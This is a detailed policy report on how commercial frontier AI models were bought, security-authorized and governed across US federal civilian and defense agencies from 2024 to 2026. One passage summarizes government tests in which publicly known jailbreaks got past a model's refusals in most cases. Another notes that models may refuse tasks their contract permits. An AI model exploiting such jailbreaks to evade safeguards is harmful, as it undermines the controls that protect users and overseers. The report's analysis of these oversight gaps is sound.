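# Frontier AI models in US federal civilian and defense systems, 2024 to 2026

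## How a commercial AI model is approved for federal use

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Private companies build them mainly for businesses and the public, but between 2024 and 2026 the United States government also became a large customer. Civilian agencies moved from scattered trials to everyday office use. The Defense Department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, began using the models for staff work and military planning, and on classified networks, which are separate computer networks that carry secret information.

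Before a federal agency uses a commercial AI model, the government must buy access, judge whether the computer system around the model protects government data, and decide whether AI suits the particular job. The developer also sets its own limits on use. Different people make these decisions using different evidence, and a yes on one does not decide the others.

### Buying access

The most direct way for a civilian agency to buy an AI model is through the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of standing contracts that the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buyer, negotiates with commercial suppliers. A GSA contracting officer reviews the supplier, its prices and its terms before signing the standing contract, and an agency's own contracting officer then places an order under it. GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the schedule in August 2025, and the one-dollar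 offers that followed changed only the price. Josh Gruenbaum, who ran GSA's purchasing arm, said the agency was focusing on models that prioritize truthfulness and accuracy, but GSA did not describe any test of the three products for these qualities.

An agency can also get access to a model through a cloud company it already pays. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models inside its government cloud as Azure OpenAI Service, so an agency with an Azure contract may not need a separate one with OpenAI. ChatGPT Gov also relies on Azure. The agency installs it in its own Azure cloud and manages security and compliance itself (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Gov*, 2025).

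The Defense Department can also use other transaction agreements, which Congress permits for prototypes and exempts from most ordinary procurement rules. An agreements officer signs each one after judging the prototype useful to the military and the terms reasonable. If the prototype works and the original award was competitive, the department can move to production without a new competition. Little of the text is standard, so the two sides have more room to negotiate what the department may do with the model.

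Signing any of these gives the government the right to use the service but does not yet allow employees to put government data into it.

### FedRAMP and the authorization to operate

Each federal agency is legally responsible for the security of its own computer systems. It exercises this responsibility through an authorization to operate, a document in which a senior official (the authorizing official) accepts the risk of running a particular system with particular data. For commercial cloud services, agencies share the work of security review through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), so that each agency doesn't have to examine the same service from scratch. FedRAMP began in 2011, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022 as part of the General Services Administration (GSA).

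The company describes its system in a security plan. An outside assessor tests the system against a standard list of security controls, and the results go into a package that other agencies can reuse. *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2024), issued by Shalanda Young as director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets out who can sign the authorization. An agency's authorizing official can sign after finding the company's security acceptable, or the director of FedRAMP can sign, which suits a service that several agencies want but none has sponsored. Other agencies must then presume the assessment is adequate for their own authorizations at the same level of sensitivity or below, unless they can show a need for more or find the package seriously deficient.

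For most of this period the levels were Low, Moderate and High, according to the damage a breach could do. In May 2026 FedRAMP replaced them with classes A to D (FedRAMP, 2026). Class A is for pilots, and the other three correspond to the old levels (InfusionPoints, *FedRAMP Public Notices Explained*). FedRAMP also renamed its approval from "authorization" to "certification" because people kept mistaking it for an agency's authorization to operate (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, 2026).

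FedRAMP reported in January 2026 that companies often mistook its approval for a government-wide permit, and that federal employees often believed they could use any approved service without asking their agency. Some agency security officials adopted services without reading the package. FedRAMP added that its proposed levels would show how much assessment material an agency had to work from, not how secure a service was overall. Young made a stronger claim, that approval makes a service's security "presumptively adequate", but also denied that it was an endorsement. In either case, FedRAMP (2026) requires the agency to issue an authorization to operate for every federal system that uses a certified service.

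FedScoop reported that delays and costly reviews in the approval process were keeping OpenAI and Anthropic from offering their models directly to agencies. This helps explain why so much early use ran through cloud companies that already had approvals.

### The Defense Department's Impact Levels

FedRAMP's standard requirements do not cover national security systems, which are government systems used for intelligence, for commanding forces, in weapons or for classified work. A separate interagency committee sets the security rules for these systems. An unclassified system that directly serves a military operation may well fall into this category, though Pentagon payroll software does not. OMB's rules on how agencies may use AI also exclude national security systems.

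The department applies its own scale in addition to FedRAMP's. The *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's networks, sorts cloud services into levels by the information they may hold. Levels 1 and 3 no longer exist.

| Impact Level | Information | Company staff who may have access | Usual connection |
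|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public, or unclassified and of low sensitivity | Anyone, foreign nationals included | Internet |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information: not secret, but under legal or policy safeguards | US citizens, nationals and other "US persons" | The department's unclassified network |
| IL5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | As for IL4, with deeper background checks for some staff | The department's unclassified network |
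| IL6 | Classified, up to Secret | US citizens with the right clearance | The Secret network |

At IL6, the company must also run the service on equipment that no outside customers use. The scale does not cover Top Secret material, which falls under the intelligence agencies' rules.

DISA's *DoD Cloud Authorization Process* (2024) describes two approvals, each signed by a different official. The part of the Defense Department that wants a service sponsors it and provides at least two analysts for the review. An outside assessor tests the service, a joint team from DISA and the sponsor checks the results, and DISA's authorizing official then signs a provisional authorization with an expiry date and conditions. This authorization covers the service's general risk. The command or office that will use the service, called the "mission owner", also needs an authorization to operate, signed by its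 own authorizing official.

In the second decision, which DISA describes as one about "mission risk", the official reviews test results and known weaknesses, orders more testing if necessary, and sets conditions for operating the service securely with that office's data and connections. The listed duties do not include judging the mission itself. The stated purpose of the conditions is secure operation, though an official could perhaps also use them to keep a chatbot away from certain work.

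### Rules on the use, and the developer's own limits

OMB's April 2025 memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which replaced a 2024 predecessor, sets the rules for particular uses of AI in civilian agencies. It requires extra safeguards, including testing before deployment, when a use significantly affects people's rights or safety. The same chatbot may therefore need no special review for drafting memos but a thorough one for sorting benefit claims. Each agency carries out these safeguards itself, and its chief AI officer can waive some of them. The Defense Department's equivalent rules are in military law and the department's own directives. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, for example, requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

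The developer's usage policy lists what customers may not do with the model. A government buyer accepts the policy or negotiates changes when it signs the contract. OpenAI applied its ordinary usage policies to ChatGPT Gov, even though each agency would run the software in its own cloud.

A model declines some requests because of how its developer trained it, and it keeps that tendency whether it runs in a Secret cloud or on a public website. No official formally approves that tendency. The model may decline a task that the contract permits or comply with a request that the contract forbids.

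### What a security authorization leaves untested

Officials may use "vetting" for any of three kinds of review, which makes them easy to confuse. In a data security review, assessors look for ways that outsiders or unauthorized insiders could read, alter or block government information. In a model behavior review, testers check how often the model gets facts wrong, whether it deceives users or works around instructions, and whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. In a review of a particular use, reviewers examine one job, the errors the model is likely to make in it, the people those errors would hurt, and the human checks in place.

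FedRAMP and the Impact Levels deal with data security. Young told FedRAMP to verify the confidentiality, integrity and availability of cloud services. In computer security, integrity means that nobody has altered data without permission, not that the data are true. A chatbot that invents a court case has breached none of the three, because no intruder has read anything, no stored data have changed, and the service has stayed up. Assessors check logins, encryption, patching and staff screening, and a service can pass all these checks even if its model makes things up or misleads its users. Young's memorandum does provide for "red team" exercises, a term that AI developers also use for attempts to provoke bad behavior from a model, but these exercises are part of testing a cloud service's security.

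The paperwork bears this out. Before DISA opens a review, a sponsor must submit a readiness report, a security plan, a plan for the security assessment, an addendum for defense requirements and a description of the system's architecture. No evaluation of a model is on the list. FedRAMP had a chance to add one when it drew up criteria specifically for chatbots. In August 2025 FedRAMP (2025) began to fast-track conversational AI services that met five conditions:

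- business features such as single sign-on and control over who can do what;
- a guarantee to keep customer data separate, including anything a model learns from it;
- demand from at least five large agencies, or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers;
- a place on GSA's Multiple Award Schedule;
- readiness to meet the requirements of FedRAMP's newer, faster process within two months.

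ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the priority list. A model could meet all five conditions regardless of its error rate. A year later, the Defense Department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to its internal AI portal with approval at Impact Level 5 (IL5). That approval covers the environment and the information the tools may handle, as eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* (2026) pointed out. Like the five conditions, it does not establish which model is accurate enough for a given task.

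There is a reasonable case for separating security review from behavioral testing. The government built FedRAMP for services such as storage and office software, where the main danger is a leak or an outage, and security assessors have no special competence to judge whether a model deceives people. Developers run their own behavioral evaluations before release, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has examined some models by agreement with their makers. The weakness is that an authorizing official can sign an authorization without having seen any of those results.

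Under its 2026 rules, FedRAMP forbids agencies to demand information from a certified service beyond what FedRAMP requires, unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a "demonstrable need" and notifies FedRAMP. The rule is meant to spare companies from answering the same security questions dozens of times. Read literally, it would also apply to a security office that wanted a developer's deception tests in the package. An agency could presumably still ask for them in its purchase contract, or run its own tests.

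### When the model behind a service changes

A security authorization is granted to a cloud service, and the AI model is one component of that service. Developers replace their models every few months, and what happens next depends on how the provider classifies the change.

FedRAMP distinguishes between routine upkeep, "adaptive" changes that need some planning but bring no significant new security risk, and "transformative" changes that alter the service's risks. Its older and current rules both give adding a model to an approved AI service as an example of an adaptive change, provided that customer data do not flow to any new service. Replacing a model with its successor presumably counts as adaptive too.

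Under the older procedure in FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, a provider still needed the agency's consent to make an adaptive change. The provider analyzed the security impact, an outside assessor wrote a test plan, and the agency's authorizing official approved both before the provider made the change. The assessor then tested the result, and the official could require the provider to fix problems or restore the previous version. For small changes, a letter from the assessor sometimes replaced the full plan and report.

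FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) requires providers to give notice of changes instead of obtaining consent. The provider decides which category a change belongs to and keeps records that FedRAMP can inspect. It must tell its agency customers about an adaptive change within ten business days after finishing it, so employees can use a new model for two weeks before their security office learns of it. FedRAMP proposed much of this in draft guidance in May 2025, which let the provider alone classify changes and waived the need to consult an outside assessor about adaptive ones. The draft contained no AI examples, and the example about adding models came later. Providers could adopt the new rules from July 4, 2026, and those certified under FedRAMP's older process must follow them from January 2027, with a grace period until June.

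An AI feature that handles federal data in a new way, such as by training on it, counts as a transformative change. The provider must announce its plans 30 business days ahead, confirm them 10 business days ahead, and report after finishing the change and again after checking the result. Agencies normally receive notice but cannot veto even these changes, though an agency that objects can withdraw its own authorization to operate.

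The end of the old approval step removes a point at which an agency official learned of a new model beforehand and could reject it. It does not remove a test of model behavior, because the old step was a security check.

The Defense Department kept more of the older procedure, at least in the January 2025 edition of its guide. The provider reports any significant change it plans to make. DISA warns every office that uses the service and reviews how the change is likely to affect the security of the department's networks. An outside assessor tests the service again after the change. Each office has to work out what the change means for its own use.

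### One analyst, three sets of documents

Suppose an analyst in a defense agency wants a chatbot to summarize public reports at first, then sensitive unclassified files, and later Secret ones. The chatbot needs more approvals at each stage, as described below.

| Documents | Approvals added | Who gives them |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Purchase, including the developer's usage policy | Contracting or agreements officer |
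| | FedRAMP authorization at Moderate or High, which the department accepts for IL2 | Another agency's authorizing official, or the director of FedRAMP |
| | Authorization to operate | The analyst's agency |
| | Review of the use, if the task calls for one | The analyst's agency |
| Sensitive unclassified | Provisional authorization at IL4 or IL5 | DISA's authorizing official |
| | Permission to connect to the department's network | DISA's connection office |
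| | New or wider authorization to operate | The analyst's agency |
| Secret | Provisional authorization at IL6 | DISA's authorizing official |
| | Contract terms for classified work, and clearances for the company and its staff | Contracting officer and security agencies |
| | Authorization to operate on the Secret network | The analyst's agency |

Azure OpenAI Service went through these stages in about six months. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI, including GPT-4o, Approved as a Service* (2024) announced in August 2024 that the FedRAMP High authorization of Microsoft's government cloud now covered the service. By early September, DISA had added it to that cloud's authorization at IL4 and IL5. DISA approved it for Secret data in early February 2025, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025), and it gained approval for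 Microsoft's Top Secret cloud at about the same time. In the first two steps, reviewers extended the cloud's existing approvals, so OpenAI's models entered government systems under Microsoft's authorizations.

The table adds a stage each time the documents become more sensitive. If the documents stay Secret but the task changes from summarizing reports to suggesting targets for a strike, the data need no more protection, so the change does not necessarily require a new security authorization. The analyst's permission to go ahead would depend on the department's rules for that use and the developer's contract terms. In practice, the model could also refuse the task.

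## 2024: first deployments and first federal rules

At the start of 2024, OpenAI and Meta both banned military use of their models, and the White House was still drafting rules for how agencies should use AI. OpenAI loosened its ban before Meta did.

### The companies change their policies

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that a rewritten policy had dropped "military and warfare". The new policy prohibited customers from harming themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example. OpenAI said it rewrote the page to make it clearer.

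Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company wanted to pursue national security uses that fit its mission. OpenAI was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and it told the technology site Verdict that the old ban might have ruled out that work. Felix said the ban on weapons applied to armed forces too, but would not say whether the wider ban on harm covered all military use.

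Heidy Khlaaf, an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, objected that the new policy emphasized legality over safety. Much of warfare is lawful, and Khlaaf expected the errors and biases of language models to add to civilian casualties. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, pointed out that the new wording could still allow support for military operations as long as the product was not itself a weapon. Much of the defense work AI companies took on that year was of this kind, such as intelligence analysis and planning. In December, OpenAI moved closer to weapons work by agreeing to work with the weapons maker Anduril on defenses against drones.

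According to *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024), OpenAI was looking for defense customers by October. It had teamed up with Carahsoft, which resells technology to the government. The Defense Department then had 83 active contracts for generative AI, worth between $4 million and $60 million each. None named OpenAI as the contractor, though its models could have reached the department through other firms.

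Anthropic kept its general restrictions and made exceptions for agencies it selected. Its usage policy lets it adapt the restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it considers the remaining safeguards adequate. In June 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced the first such exceptions and the arrival of two Claude 3 models in Amazon's online marketplace for intelligence agencies and in Amazon's government cloud. The exceptions allowed legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic's examples were fighting human trafficking, uncovering covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of military activity early enough for diplomacy to work. The agencies still could not use Claude for disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations, or the design or use of weapons.

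Anthropic also limited the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2 on its own scale of how dangerous a model's capabilities are. No Claude model had yet reached level 3, so the limit excluded none of them at the time. The exceptions were in contracts, and the public had only the company's summary. Restrictions of this kind led to Anthropic's break with the Defense Department in early 2026.

Meta followed in November. Its policy for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, banned military, warfare, nuclear and espionage uses, but NDTV reported that the company was making an exception for US defense agencies and their contractors. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) named 14 companies that would bring Llama to the government. Oracle was using it to digest aircraft maintenance documents, and Scale AI was training it further for planning operations and identifying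 adversaries' vulnerabilities.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that the world would probably settle on a common open-source standard for AI and that democracies would be better off if it were American rather than Chinese. He also said governments had a responsibility to use AI ethically and in line with international law. The announcement did not list any military uses that would remain prohibited or describe any tests for the new work. Meta would have had trouble enforcing such a list because IBM was offering Llama to national security agencies in data centers the agencies managed themselves. A developer has no practical way to monitor or withdraw a model that runs on a customer's own computers.

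### The first secure deployments

In May 2024 Microsoft announced that it had put a model based on GPT-4 on a cloud with no internet connection, for US intelligence agencies to use on top-secret material. Manson (2024) reported in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* that the project had taken 18 months and included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. About 10,000 people would in theory have access. The agencies were eager for such a tool. A month earlier, Sheetal Patel, an assistant director at the CIA, had told a conference that the first country to use generative AI on its intelligence would win a race.

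Microsoft designed the system mainly to prevent leaks. The model could read files that analysts gave it but could not learn from them, so one user's secrets would not appear in answers to another. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive in charge, said this kept the model "clean". The design did not make the answers more accurate. An isolated model also does not receive its developer's corrections to the public version until someone installs a new copy.

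The service went live on May 2. Manson reported five days later that the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it, though Chappell said it was already answering questions. This may not be a serious concern, since accreditors often need a running system to test, and Microsoft did not say that analysts were already entering classified information. The CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not immediately comment. If the Top Secret approval that Azure OpenAI Service gained in early 2025 covered the same system, the review took about nine months. It is not publicly known what the agencies tested the model for beyond data security.

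Claude became available for classified defense work in November 2024 through Palantir, which makes data analysis software for the military and intelligence agencies. Palantir, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services announced that US defense and intelligence agencies could use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's AI platform, which ran on Amazon's cloud. The hosting environment had IL6 approval, so it could hold data classified up to Secret. The companies expected officials to use Claude to process large amounts of data, find patterns, review documents and make better-informed decisions under time pressure, while still making the decisions themselves.

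The announcement mentioned only one review, the security accreditation of the hosting. Its evidence that Claude performed well was an American insurer's use of 78 AI agents, powered by Claude and Palantir's software, to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours. That result has little bearing on how often Claude would misread an intelligence report. Anthropic had tested the models before their public release, but neither it nor Palantir described a test on military tasks. The announcement also did not explain how Anthropic's June exceptions, which the company had described in terms of foreign intelligence analysis, applied to the defense agencies that could now use Claude.

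### The budget office's rules

On March 28, 2024, OMB, the White House budget office, issued its first binding rules on agencies' use of AI in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), a memorandum known as M-24-10. The rules depended on the effect of each use, regardless of which model the agency chose. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to important government services. It was "safety-impacting" if its output produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

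Whether the rules covered a use depended largely on the words "principal basis". Denying a benefit mainly because of a chatbot's summary would be a rights-impacting use, but using the same chatbot to polish the denial letter probably would not. To reduce disputes, Young listed purposes that agencies had to presume were covered, including risk assessments in immigration cases, medical diagnosis, predictive policing and the application of physical force. An agency's chief AI officer could overrule the presumption after a documented risk assessment.

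For a covered use, the agency had to complete three steps before starting or continuing:

1. Write an impact assessment that set out the purpose, the expected benefits, the risks and the quality of the data. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency was not to use the AI.
2. Test the AI in conditions as close as possible to the real ones. An agency without access to the model itself could send it queries and study the answers, or give test data to the vendor.
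3. Have an office that had not helped develop the system review the assessment and the test results.

Once the AI was in use, the agency had to monitor it, train its operators, keep humans in charge of the most consequential decisions and repeat the real-world tests at least once a year. For rights-impacting uses, the agency also had to check for discrimination, consult the people affected, tell them about adverse decisions and, where practicable, let them appeal to a human.

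These rules addressed part of the gap that security authorizations leave. Young told agencies to make the independent review part of an existing approval process, such as the authorization to operate, so that officials deciding whether to run a covered system would have evidence of how the AI behaved. Agencies also had to retest a system after any change that made earlier evaluations misleading. Replacing the model behind an existing chatbot could therefore require retesting even if the new model posed no new security risk.

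Agencies had to stop any covered use that did not comply by December 1, 2024. An agency could ask OMB for an extension of up to one year for a particular use that could not feasibly meet the deadline. Its chief AI officer could also waive a requirement that would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer had to justify each waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and, where the law allowed, publish a summary.

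Intelligence agencies did not have to follow the minimum practices. The memorandum also excluded AI in national security systems, so it did not apply to Microsoft's isolated GPT-4 or to Claude on Palantir's Secret-level system. It did apply to the Defense Department's ordinary administrative systems, although the department could report totals to OMB instead of listing each use publicly.

According to OMB's (2024) summary of comments on the draft, commenters warned that the definition of a national security system was too broad. They feared that agencies could exempt systems with only a trivial security purpose, including systems for law enforcement and immigration. The final memorandum still excluded national security systems. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, praised the wide range of uses presumed to affect rights and safety but said that the exceptions and waivers significantly undercut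 the protections. Publishing details of an intelligence system could help an adversary. That is a fair reason for separate rules on secrecy, but it does not explain why intelligence agencies should skip the tests. In March 2024, the separate rules for classified work did not yet exist.

OMB's second memorandum, M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), dealt with purchasing and came closest to requiring evidence about how a general-purpose chatbot behaves. The relevant provisions covered generative AI that an agency bought for broad use by more than one of its offices, without being able to define every use beforehand. They applied whether the agency bought a chatbot through the Multiple Award Schedule or added one to an existing cloud contract.

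Each such contract had to require the vendor to document its testing before and after deployment, its red-teaming results and the steps it took to fix any problems. Young encouraged agencies to ask for results on false content, dangerous recommendations, information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and people's tendency to over-rely on AI. Agencies also had to compare products under realistic conditions before choosing one. Agencies did not have to reject a model with poor results, and much of the evidence would come from the vendor.

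The budget office's 2024 memorandum also told agencies to consider asking vendors for protections against unlawful use by government employees. One example was a model that refuses prompts asking for prohibited outputs.

These provisions applied to few purchases. Contracts for rights- or safety-impacting uses had to comply by December 1, 2024, but the memorandum covered other AI only in solicitations and renewals from late March 2025 onward. OMB replaced both memoranda in early April 2025, so the testing clauses for ordinary chatbots applied to new solicitations for less than two weeks. Like M-24-10, the purchasing memorandum excluded national security systems.

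### The October 2024 memorandum and framework

President Biden set rules for those systems on October 24, 2024, when he signed a National Security Memorandum on AI. In the memorandum, the White House (2024) predicted that shared, general-purpose AI would take over many functions that had needed separate, specialized tools, and it wanted national security agencies to adopt such systems faster. SecurityWeek reported that the accompanying framework directed agencies to expand their use of the most advanced AI but prohibited certain uses.

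The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) applied the approach of M-24-10 to military and intelligence work. It required military AI to operate within a responsible human chain of command, and it prohibited a number of uses outright. Among other things, agencies could not use AI to:

- track or target people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, such as free speech;
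- infer someone's religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data alone;
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike, unless the agency had rigorously tested the system and trained staff oversaw the estimate;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status;
- remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

The next tier down was "high-impact" uses, which agencies could pursue with safeguards. These uses included identifying people in real time using only biometrics for military or law enforcement action, and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. The safeguards resembled those of M-24-10: a risk assessment, realistic testing, independent review, trained operators and human oversight. Agencies had about six months to put them in place, and their chief AI officers could grant waivers.

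The framework contained the first White House rules requiring behavioral testing for particular uses of AI on classified networks. It came nearly six months after Microsoft's deployment of GPT-4 went live, and the deadline for the safeguards was April 2025, well after Claude became available on Palantir's platform. A general assistant that summarized reports could also fall outside the high-impact category, for the same reason that a chatbot used to polish letters fell outside the civilian rules.

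The government's prohibitions were narrower than the companies' in some respects. Anthropic and OpenAI still prohibited the use of AI to design or operate weapons, but the framework did not. The framework's rule on tracking people prohibited surveillance based solely on protected activity, but not other lawful domestic surveillance. An agency could therefore comply with the framework and still violate its contract with a developer.

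### The first government tests of new models

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release, and the institute would study the models' capabilities and risks and suggest safety improvements. The institute also planned to work closely with its UK counterpart. According to Anthropic, the UK institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June and shared the results with the US institute.

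The two institutes published their first joint test in November, of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released the month before. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and tried to break its safeguards. In the hacking test, the US institute gave the model 40 publicly available security challenges. Claude solved 32.5 percent of them, and the best comparison model solved 35 percent.

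The US institute tested the model's safeguards with publicly known "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In most cases the model gave answers that the safeguards should have blocked. The institute noted that researchers had found similar weaknesses in other companies' models. A determined federal employee could therefore probably get past the refusals, which made them a weak substitute for an agency's own controls.

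In December the institutes published a test of o1, an OpenAI model built to reason at length before answering. The model solved 45 percent of the same security challenges, including some cryptography problems that no comparison model had solved. The published test also covered biology and software development, but not safeguards.

None of these results could stop a federal deployment. The agreements were voluntary and gave the institute no power to delay a release, and no rule required an agency to wait for a test before using a model. Young allowed agencies to accept the institute's documentation as part of what a chatbot vendor had to provide, but not as a decision on whether to buy. The institute described its findings as preliminary and did not rule on whether either model was safe to release. Its tests measured what a model could help someone do, such as break into a computer, so an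 intelligence officer would have learned little from them about how reliably Claude summarized reports.

The October memorandum expanded the testing without making it compulsory. It made the Commerce Department the companies' main contact for "voluntary unclassified pre-deployment safety testing" (quoted in Center for Health Security, 2024). FedScoop reported that the institute was to seek preliminary tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days. Agencies that ran or paid for safety evaluations had to send it the results within 30 days of finishing, according to JD Supra's *President Biden Signs First National Security Memorandum Focused on AI*. Sharing results could have helped agencies learn from each other's tests, but a poor result would not have obliged anyone to act.

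### Task Force Lima

The Defense Department had been studying generative AI since August 2023, when Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks set up Task Force Lima under its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The task force was to find out where the technology could help, coordinate the department's scattered experiments and recommend ways to control the risks. In a speech that November, quoted by The Intercept, Hicks said that most available systems were not yet "technically mature enough" to comply with the department's ethical principles for AI.

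The task force examined hundreds of tasks that military and civilian staff had proposed for generative AI. It concluded that the technology was promising enough to begin pilots and identified 15 areas to start with. These included office functions such as finance, personnel and procurement, and military functions such as command and control, operational planning, intelligence, cyber operations, autonomous systems, and weapons development and testing.

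In December 2024 the department replaced the task force with the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which the CDAO ran with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. The cell had about $100 million from the 2024 and 2025 budgets for pilots, computing and experiments. Its main job was to get frontier models into use quickly in areas that included weapons development, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard policies still prohibited.

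## January to June 2025: ChatGPT Gov, Claude Gov and new federal rules

President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). Biden's order had called for both OMB's rules on agency use and the National Security Memorandum, so most of the 2024 policy traced back to it. Revoking the order did not cancel that policy, and Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) notes that the revocation did not address what agencies had already done under the order.

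Three days later Trump signed a replacement, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". According to ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025), officials had to write an action plan, review the policies that stemmed from Biden's order, and suspend or revise any that conflicted with the new one. The 2024 rules on civilian use still applied until OMB finished its part of that work in April.

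### ChatGPT Gov

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov on January 28. An agency can install it in Microsoft's commercial Azure cloud or the separate Azure cloud for government. The agency's staff decide who can log in and work out which security rules apply. OpenAI's examples of these rules were IL5, FedRAMP High, the rules for criminal justice records and the export controls on military technology. The company expected this arrangement to speed up agencies' internal approvals for using ChatGPT Gov with sensitive, non-public data.

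ChatGPT Gov used GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship model at the time. Employees could upload text and images, save and share conversations within their agency's workspace, and build "custom GPTs", versions of the chatbot set up for particular tasks. Administrators had a console for managing users and sign-on.

FedRAMP had not yet approved ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version that OpenAI hosts itself, and OpenAI was seeking approval at the Moderate and High levels. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, called it a "long process" and could not give a timeline, NBC Bay Area reported, but he said Trump was looking at ways to streamline it. Felipe Millon, who led federal sales, thought customers might be using ChatGPT Gov within a month. This was possible because agencies would host ChatGPT Gov themselves on Azure, so they could rely on Azure's existing approvals and issue their own authorizations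 to operate.

OpenAI did not describe any test of GPT-4o on government tasks. In the demonstration for reporters, a new federal employee used the chatbot to plan five weeks of work, draft a memo and translate it. Mistakes in such tasks are usually easy to fix, but Millon expected agencies with sensitive data, such as those in defense, law enforcement and health care, to benefit most. Los Alamos National Laboratory was studying how scientists could use models like GPT-4o safely in laboratories, but OpenAI did not make the launch depend on the results.

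OpenAI said that more than 90,000 people at over 3,500 federal, state and local agencies had sent more than 18 million messages on ChatGPT since the start of 2024. That is about 26 users per agency and 200 messages per user over roughly 13 months. The figures cover earlier versions of ChatGPT and do not separate federal use from state and local use. The Air Force Research Laboratory used ChatGPT Enterprise for administrative work and basic coding, while Minnesota's translation office used ChatGPT Team.

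### M-25-21: the new rules on use

On April 3, 2025, OMB director Russell Vought signed two memoranda, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it, which replaced the two from 2024. A 2020 law required guidance on agencies' use of AI, so the administration could not withdraw the old rules without replacing them. Vought kept their basic method, including the "principal basis" test for deciding which uses need extra safeguards.

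| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | One category, "high-impact" |
| Uses presumed to be covered | Long lists; only the chief AI officer could make an exception, after a risk assessment | A shorter list; another official can make an exception by notifying the chief AI officer in writing |
| Before use | Impact assessment, testing, independent review | The same, plus an official's signature accepting the risk |
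| During use | Monitoring, training and human oversight; new real-world tests at least yearly | Monitoring, training and human oversight; the agency sets the schedule for reassessment |
| Deadline | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |
| Extensions | Up to one year, with OMB's consent | No provision |
| Waivers | By the chief AI officer, if a practice would raise overall risk or obstruct critical operations | Same grounds |
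| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt under certain conditions |
| National security systems | Excluded | Excluded |

Merging the two categories extended one protection and did not by itself weaken the rules. Young had required human review and appeals only for rights-impacting uses, while OMB now required them for all high-impact uses "when appropriate". The shorter list matters more, because agencies now have to recognize for themselves when a use missing from it meets the general definition of high-impact AI. Brookings noticed that the list omitted election infrastructure and copying a person's likeness without consent. It also omitted emotion detection, the monitoring of students and recommendations about child custody.

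People affected by a decision lost several other protections. Agencies no longer had to test whether a system performed worse for some demographic groups, tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them, or offer a human alternative where practicable. They still had to record whether the data included information about legally protected groups and describe any plans to prevent unlawful discrimination. The right to appeal is less useful without the notice, because someone who loses a benefit may learn of the loss under other laws but not that an AI system contributed to it.

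OMB also dropped the rule that a system's benefits must meaningfully outweigh its risks. Instead, an independent reviewer documents concerns for the official who formally accepts the risk. This makes one person clearly responsible, but OMB wanted that person to be at the "lowest appropriate level" and encouraged agencies to choose someone accountable for the program's results, who has an obvious reason to approve the system. Agencies must still stop using a system if they cannot properly reduce its risks.

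The 2024 rules had linked the decision to accept AI risk to the authorization of the computer system. A footnote in M-25-21 separates the two, so a security official can again approve a system without seeing how its model performed.

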